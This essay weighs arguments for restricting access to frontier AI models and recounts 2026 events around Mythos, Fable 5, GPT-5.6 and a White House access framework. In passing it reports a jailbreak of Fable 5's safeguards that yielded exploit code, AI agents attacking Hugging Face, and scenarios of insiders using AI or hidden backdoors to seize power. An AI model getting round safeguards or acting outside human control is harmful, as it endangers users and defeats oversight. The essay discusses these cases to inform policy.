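But waiting has permanent effects too. A patient who dies before a new medicine arrives does not benefit from its later release. A company that keeps a strong model to itself may also use the time to build a position that others can't challenge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies or countries at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale. The company could still publish the weights after the delay, but by then the balance of power might have changed permanently.

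A defender can reply that most of these losses grow with the length of the delay, whereas dangerous weights can spread in a day. That reply is fair for a short delay in which somebody is gathering evidence, as with GPT-2, but weak when nobody has said what further evidence would settle the question. Waiting also loses its value once another developer publishes comparable weights.

This argument applies only to publishing weights, so it doesn't justify vetting ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI can cut off a customer who uses a model on its servers, though it can't undo what the customer has already done with it.

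### A head start for defenders

An AI model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help people repair them or use them to break in. Repairs take time to write, test and install. Other developers will soon have equally good models, and some of those will reach attackers. The developer of the first such model should therefore give it to trusted defenders before anyone else.

OpenAI acted on this reasoning in April 2026. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. They would get a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work, and OpenAI wanted this in place before it released stronger models. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI describes the aim as "democratizing access to the defensive tools" that trusted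 actors should have. This democratises use only for people who pass OpenAI's checks.

A remark by Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, makes restriction harder to justify. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quotes her saying that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". Mid-tier systems already help them with phishing and malware. If so, keeping the strongest model from the public doesn't take away the tools these groups already use, and a small hospital that isn't on the list has to face them without the best tools available.

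The hospital may still benefit without using the model. If a vetted team finds and repairs a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. This works best for widely used software with a well-staffed maintainer, and worst for old or custom-built systems that nobody on the access list maintains. Covering those systems is a reason to make the list long and varied, but a longer list is also easier for an attacker to get onto. Developers disagree about where to stop. Help Net Security contrasts OpenAI's plan to expand access with Anthropic's tighter control.

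### A slowdown among a few developers

The last argument is about the pace of development:

1. A developer that slows down alone bears the competitive cost, while most of the safety benefit goes to everybody else.
2. Developers will therefore slow down only if their rivals do too.
3. A few developers can reach an agreement and check that the others are keeping it more easily than hundreds can.
4. So it is safer if only a few organisations can build frontier models.

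The first premise is well supported. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collective-action problem, and experts surveyed for the paper named race pressure as a cause of the most severe risks.

On the third, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI is unusually easy to oversee. Training the largest models requires expensive data centres and advanced chips, so international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could require five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

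But the conclusion doesn't follow. If cost already keeps the number of frontier developers low, a government can regulate the existing ones without protecting them from newcomers. Belfield proposes regulation of this kind, in which companies would notify the government before a large training run and might eventually need its approval, an international agency would monitor compliance, and only those who accepted oversight could buy large numbers of advanced chips. This would give public bodies central control over developers without giving companies any special authority over their users.

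Belfield also says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or new ways of spreading out training made frontier models cheaper to build. Open-weight models were only months behind the best private ones in 2026, so a slowdown agreed among the leading American companies would not last long unless the developers of open-weight models joined. A few months could still help if the companies had urgent safety work to finish. But companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to keep competitors out, so someone outside the group should be able to see what they have agreed.

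### Central control as a danger in itself

Ball, in his essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, points out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of large numbers of people, including soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes. If machines can enforce orders and do the paperwork, and the state can fund itself from the output of data centres, it may no longer need anyone's consent. Ball warns that this could happen even if people continued to vote.

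*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the argument in more detail for the army and police. A government can't treat its security forces or their communities too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Automation would weaken both checks. Better surveillance could also let a state predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it.

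A seizure of power could also start inside an AI company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined in 2025 how a small group might use AI to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) includes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, they could start using it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways somebody could take over an automated army, including hidden backdoors and instructions that insiders add to the system.

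These scenarios help to show which restrictions made in the name of safety are dangerous. A company that keeps its best model from the public but uses it freely inside widens the gap in power between its staff and everybody else, creating the situation in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company that stops training stronger models doesn't create that situation, because its staff give up the ability too. Wide access is not complete protection, because a government with a thousand times as much computing power as its opponents could run a thousand times as many copies of the same model.

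Companies could also gain power through the rules themselves. A leading developer might support licensing requirements that it can easily afford but a new competitor can't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this as one way front-runners could use temporary influence to entrench themselves. Belfield would address this by applying the strictest rules only above a threshold of computing power, so that the cost of complying is small compared with the cost of training. That protects small developers as long as lawmakers keep the threshold up to date.

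Another objection is that central control makes society less resilient. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. When thousands of applications rely on one company's model, a flaw in it affects all of them. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society, which means giving defenders wide access to AI. But a company can fix a model on its own servers for all its users at once, which isn't possible with open weights. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the greater danger comes from flaws in a shared model or from what people do with their own copies.

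Ball proposes a balance of power like the one the American founders wanted, in which powerful institutions keep one another in check. He says the balance has failed in one direction if any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, and in the other if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He would accept some loss of security and economic growth to protect individual autonomy.

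His alternative to gatekeeping is to hold people responsible for what they do with AI. When a system takes a high-stakes action that affects a bystander's body or property, the action should be traceable to a person or an organisation. In many other settings, people should be able to use AI anonymously. Accountability would work well against fraud or negligence, where the threat of punishment matters. It would do little against the people Bostrom worries about, who don't mind being caught. Some restriction in advance may be unavoidable for them.

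Ball acknowledges that his principles are in tension and says his team has many more questions than answers. He adds that decentralisation does not address AI systems that act outside human control, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The essay gives no test for when a risk is serious enough for collective action, so a company that wanted to restrict a model and a customer who objected could both cite it in support.

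### How experts rank the danger

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some idea of how seriously specialists take the concentration of power. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

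The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

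| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, but the 0.02 gap between it and the three risks above it is too small to matter. When the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%. The specialists therefore consider power centralisation, the main danger that central control might worsen, about as serious as the dangers it might reduce.

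The study is much weaker as a guide to probabilities. Its 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from power centralisation is 12.1% to 24.8%. The participants were specialists in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. There are also no past cases from which to estimate how often AI leads to an extreme concentration of power.

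The category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", is also broad, so an expert who expected growing inequality and one who feared a coup could have given the same answer. The researchers did not ask whether restricting access to AI would raise or lower the risk. One participant called this risk perhaps the most stubborn of them all, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That would be true whether or not they restricted access, but a restriction could add to their advantage.

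### What a few months are worth

Several of the arguments depend on how long a restriction stays useful. If anyone can download an equally capable model next month, a company that restricts its own model gains very little time.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on the group's overall index of capability. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had grown slightly since October 2025.

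The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind in a test, published in September, of whether models could follow photographs of furniture assembly. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the models have. A company that restricts a model because of its hacking skills should therefore use the cyber estimate, and one that is worried about biology needs a separate estimate.

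An example with invented numbers shows why the length matters. Suppose a company limits a new model to vetted defenders for T months, until rivals match it:

- The extra repairs that defenders make before attackers catch up are worth $100 million a month.
- Everybody else loses $60 million a month in benefits they would have got from the model.
- Setting up the system for vetting and monitoring users costs $150 million, however long it lasts.

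Each month brings a net benefit of $40 million, so a restriction lasting T months has a total value of 40T − 150 in millions of dollars. A nine-month restriction gains $210 million, and a three-month restriction loses $30 million. The restriction breaks even for society at 3.75 months. The gain would be only $10 million with Epoch AI's overall lag of four months, and $130 million with a lag of seven months, the upper end of the cyber estimate.

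The result depends heavily on the value of the repairs. If they were worth $80 million a month instead of $100 million, the restriction would have to last seven and a half months to break even, and a seven-month restriction would lose $10 million. If they were worth less than $60 million a month, every extra month would add to the loss. The example also assumes every month is alike. In practice, defenders might find the easiest and most serious flaws first, which would be a reason to end the restriction before rivals caught up.

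T is uncertain. A competitor with a closed model may catch up well before an open-weight developer does, and might sell access to anyone. Somebody could steal the weights in the first week. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In the example, the gain would be $10 million with a four-month gap and $410 million with a fourteen-month gap.

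The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The owners of the repaired software might get most of the $100 million, while the $60 million cost might fall on researchers and small firms that never had a chance to apply. A positive total doesn't mean that these researchers and firms are compensated.

Above all, the sum leaves out the risks of concentrated power. If the nine-month restriction raised the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.21 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel its $210 million gain. Such a disaster might happen if, for instance, the company's insiders used their head start to gain lasting control over an important market or a government's security systems. Equally, if the restriction lowered the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 0.21 points, the gain would double. Nobody can estimate either change that precisely, and the confidence interval in the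 Delphi study is about sixty times as wide as 0.21 points.

These two omitted risks may also change differently over time. The restriction's protection against attackers mostly ends when rivals catch up, but the company can keep the customers, data and political influence it gained while ahead. A longer lead makes the restriction look better in the calculation, but it also gives the company more time to gain lasting power.

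## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided who could use their strongest models for cybersecurity. By July, the White House was making that decision, according to people familiar with the matter. In between, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another to about 20 customers. These events tested the arguments for central control in practice, but the government has kept much of the evidence secret.

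### A head start for chosen defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

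Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

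Anthropic made these choices alone, though it published a lot of evidence about the model. It released test results and technical details of some flaws that developers had already patched. For many other flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let people check what Anthropic had known in April. This was good evidence that Mythos Preview could be dangerous, but it didn't explain why one company had access and its competitor didn't. Maintainers of open-source software could at least apply for access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

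OpenAI announced a rival programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, with partners including Cloudflare, Cisco and Oracle. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* describes three levels of access. The default was GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, and verified users could get a version with "Trusted Access for Cyber". ITPro reports that OpenAI kept a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited release. It also reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, joined a scheme to help them repair flaws. OpenAI also chose its own partners. Firms that wanted to build products on Daybreak filled in a form, and OpenAI contacted those it thought were a good fit.

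### What the defenders achieved

Some of the best figures on Glasswing's benefits come from Mozilla, which had early access. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%.

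Krikorian attributes the low figure to a shortage of people who can check and repair flaws. Much of the world's software depends on underfunded code, and reports from an AI model don't come with money for repairs. The projects patched 97 flaws in the roughly seven weeks after Glasswing's launch, and at that rate the rest would take about two years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports must have been recent. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about six or seven months in cyber ability, so the projects would have to work several times faster to finish before attackers could download a similarly capable model. Paying for more repairs might therefore have done more good than extending the head start.

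The numbers also don't measure how much of the benefit came from keeping the model private. Krikorian says most of the flaws are not working exploits, and a weaker model or a human expert might have found some of them.

Anthropic was not the only company with this ability for long. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be chance. OpenAI was also vetting users for the riskier work, so GPT-5.5's release did not mean that any attacker could use this ability freely.

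### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a formal role in choosing early users of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

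Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, which is standard wording in executive orders. If officials left a hospital off the list, it could complain to them but couldn't sue on the basis of the order.

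### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the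 first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned businesses that they might need to find every internal tool that called the models.

Anthropic later gave a fuller account of the evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a "jailbreak" and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the task of writing that code to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the eight models and the Amazon report could check it.

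The government still had a serious concern, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model and only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. After one jailbreak, officials could reasonably worry that hostile users would find a worse one. They may also have tried a milder remedy first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. David Sacks, whom Trump had earlier chosen to lead his AI policy, said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

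But a ban on foreign nationals was a poor match for this concern, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as easily. The ban would have made more sense as a way to keep the models from foreign governments, but it also applied to Anthropic's own engineers.

Krikorian accepted that the models' abilities were real, and was inclined to believe the officials who had seen the security briefings. His main objection was that there were no rules for turning a model off, and he argued that this power, rather than the model, needed governing. The government had published no threshold or technical finding, and offered no independent review or way to contest the order. The public therefore couldn't tell whether Sacks or Anthropic was right.

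He also thought the order was misdirected. It took a tool away from people repairing vulnerable code, while Chinese companies were publishing models with related abilities that anyone could use. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code that week, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days later. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, made a similar argument and called the shutdown reckless.

This part of the argument is weaker. The more easily attackers could find a substitute for Fable 5, the more easily defenders could too, so the shutdown would have harmed defenders less. Krikorian acknowledges that the Chinese releases don't prove parity with Mythos and that an export control can gain some time. His argument about procedure is stronger, because if officials had strong evidence, they could have given Anthropic a written reason, even a classified one.

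Outsiders were also losing a source of independent evidence. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's executive order.

### Which models came back, and for whom

The government began to relax the restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which ones. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models.

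Accounts differ on how fully access was restored. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that both models were back, and Bove says the situation was effectively the same as before the order. According to Anthropic's own statements, Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was back only for the American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, American and foreign. A short update on 1 July says that access to both models "is now restored", but doesn't mention those partners.

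Foreign partners therefore had to wait even though the export controls had ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over who could use Mythos 5, although the government no longer had an order in force against the model.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and when it returned it was slightly less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Fable passed these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If so, the shutdown produced only a small gain in safety, and Fable's users still face the extra blocks.

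### The customer-by-customer release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

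An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes this explanation and notes that nobody had defined "Mythos-like". OpenAI gave more detail in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), reporting that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. In tests on the software behind Chrome and Firefox, Sol found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. It considered some caution sensible because benchmarks can miss things, but its published results do not explain why access was limited to about 20 companies.

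It is also unclear who made the decision. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. A White House official denied giving OpenAI any approval, saying the company didn't need permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even if the official is right about the law, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

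In the post announcing the limits, OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It complied with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. This was an early test of Altman's April promise to explain changes in how OpenAI applies its principles, and the company explained itself promptly. But the explanation was of limited use to a customer who wanted access, because the government had published neither its reasons nor its criteria.

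OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. Even then, according to OpenAI's help page, people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans get the weaker Luna instead of Sol, the strongest version. That restriction is commercial, but it has a similar effect on someone who can't afford a better plan.

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who argued that staggered releases delay public access without slowing development, so the gap between the models available to the public and the labs' internal ones would keep widening.

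### The White House list and the secret framework

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating who could use the newest models before their wider release. The story, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter and a White House official who denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval. The government handled these approvals through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where companies and officials share information about software flaws.

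Companies had trouble finding out how to get on the White House's AI whitelist. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Officials presented the finished framework to the industry on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so most public knowledge of it comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must store the model securely, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employee access partly addresses Curran's worry, since it would stop a company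 from making full use of a model before the public can have it. But the review covers only the last month before release, and a lab may have been using the model internally for much longer.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that small developers may therefore catch up more easily, because they face fewer obstacles, or may lose customers who prefer a model the government has reviewed. The review also misses the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the rules.

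Foreign users also faced uncertainty. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether companies could share their models with other governments. He called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

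The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and then sued for them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for all of this. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had made in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

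Officials have a plausible reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass or show an attacker what to try. Why they need to hide the legal authority for the list is less clear. Unless they disclose it, a company that wants to contest its exclusion doesn't know what legal basis to challenge.

By the end of the year the companies had made their strongest models more widely available. Since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5.1. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. On 3 December US officials met six companies that had signed an AI accord with the administration. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors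 by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by independent board members by the end of January. These deadlines cover audits and internal controls, and do not affect who chooses the trusted partners.

### How the companies' gate passed to the government

With Glasswing and Daybreak, the companies had already built much of what a government needs to control access. They had lists of approved organisations, models with different levels of safeguards, and staff to decide who got which model. The June executive order gave officials a say in choosing the partners, and the export-control order showed what could happen to a company that resisted. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. Anthropic had launched Glasswing 101 days before CNBC reported that the White House was dictating access.

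Anthropic's warnings also made it harder for the company to argue that officials should stay out. It had told the public that models like Mythos mattered to national security and that governments had an essential role in managing the risk. In June, it argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic also had business reasons to cooperate. Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at any time. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.

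Glasswing's restricted access was not the only cause of the Commerce Department's order. Fable 5 was open to the public at the time, and the department could have issued the same order if Glasswing had never existed. The lists of approved organisations may even have softened the restrictions by giving officials an alternative to a total ban. More than 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 four days before the government lifted the controls.

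A developer that restricts access to a model should expect the government to want a say in who gets it. The developer can tell users its own criteria, but it can't promise that officials will apply them. It could protect users somewhat by publishing those criteria in advance and giving every restriction an end date. Neither measure would have stopped the order of 12 June. But if an access list is due to expire, officials who want to keep it have to ask for an extension, and the company can tell the public that they asked.

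## Have other AI developers made the same trade?

By late 2026 all the leading American AI developers, including several that had publicly defended open weights, kept the weights of their strongest models private. Meta's history is most like OpenAI's, because it once promised openness and later withheld its strongest models' weights. Anthropic, by contrast, never promised open weights.

### Meta's return to closed models

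In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. He also had a commercial reason, because selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and giving them away cost it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

A year later he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI team, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy.

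In August Zuckerberg argued for wide access again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems. He concludes that safety depends on a balance of power, and that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralisation.

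The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides before anything happens, but a biological attack can happen before a defence is ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Giving everyone the same model would not restore the balance in that case. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though he admits there is little history to go on.

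Zuckerberg also wants developers to give the government early access to new models by sharing unfinished versions during training, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models too. That may be a good way to protect a power grid, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning about a few institutions holding superintelligence. Billions of people would get a free version, but public access would also depend partly on money, because an auction would set the price of extra computing power. Roy Austin, a former Meta vice president of civil rights who now directs an AI programme at Howard University's law school, found the essay refreshing at first glance but wondered which Mark Zuckerberg had written it (Austin, 2026).

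Meta applied its new policy in October, when it released its two most capable models through its own services (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of a model from an older line. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this model, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two linked high-end Apple desktop computers. Many developers can use it for free, but the licence has some commercial terms. Meta now sells access to its best models, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024 no longer holds.

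Meta also has a safety reason to treat the two releases differently. It could not rule out that Muse Wonder without safeguards would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so this is a good argument against publishing Wonder's weights. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met the thresholds for release in Meta's safety framework.

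Meta wrote those thresholds and ran the tests. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. However, the power to review a release is weaker than the power to stop it, and Zuckerberg still controls most of the shareholders' votes.

### Anthropic and the call to slow down

Amodei has argued for years that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The Next Web describes gated access, such as through Project Glasswing, as Anthropic's alternative. The company also worries about concentrated power, including its own. In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It reasons that soldiers and officials could refuse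 to help, so a model that can replace them should be able to refuse too. This gives some protection against people who already have access to Claude, but it doesn't limit Anthropic's power to choose who gets access.

In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting such bans to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he thinks publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

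Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. For some open models, this could have the same effect as a ban. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, and no developer knew how to keep safeguards on published weights, the developer would have to keep the model closed. He would still rather test each model than assume that all open models are too dangerous to publish.

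Two months later he went further and called for all frontier developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how badly a group of them could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

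- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

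Amodei does not want to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, because researchers can study models that deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

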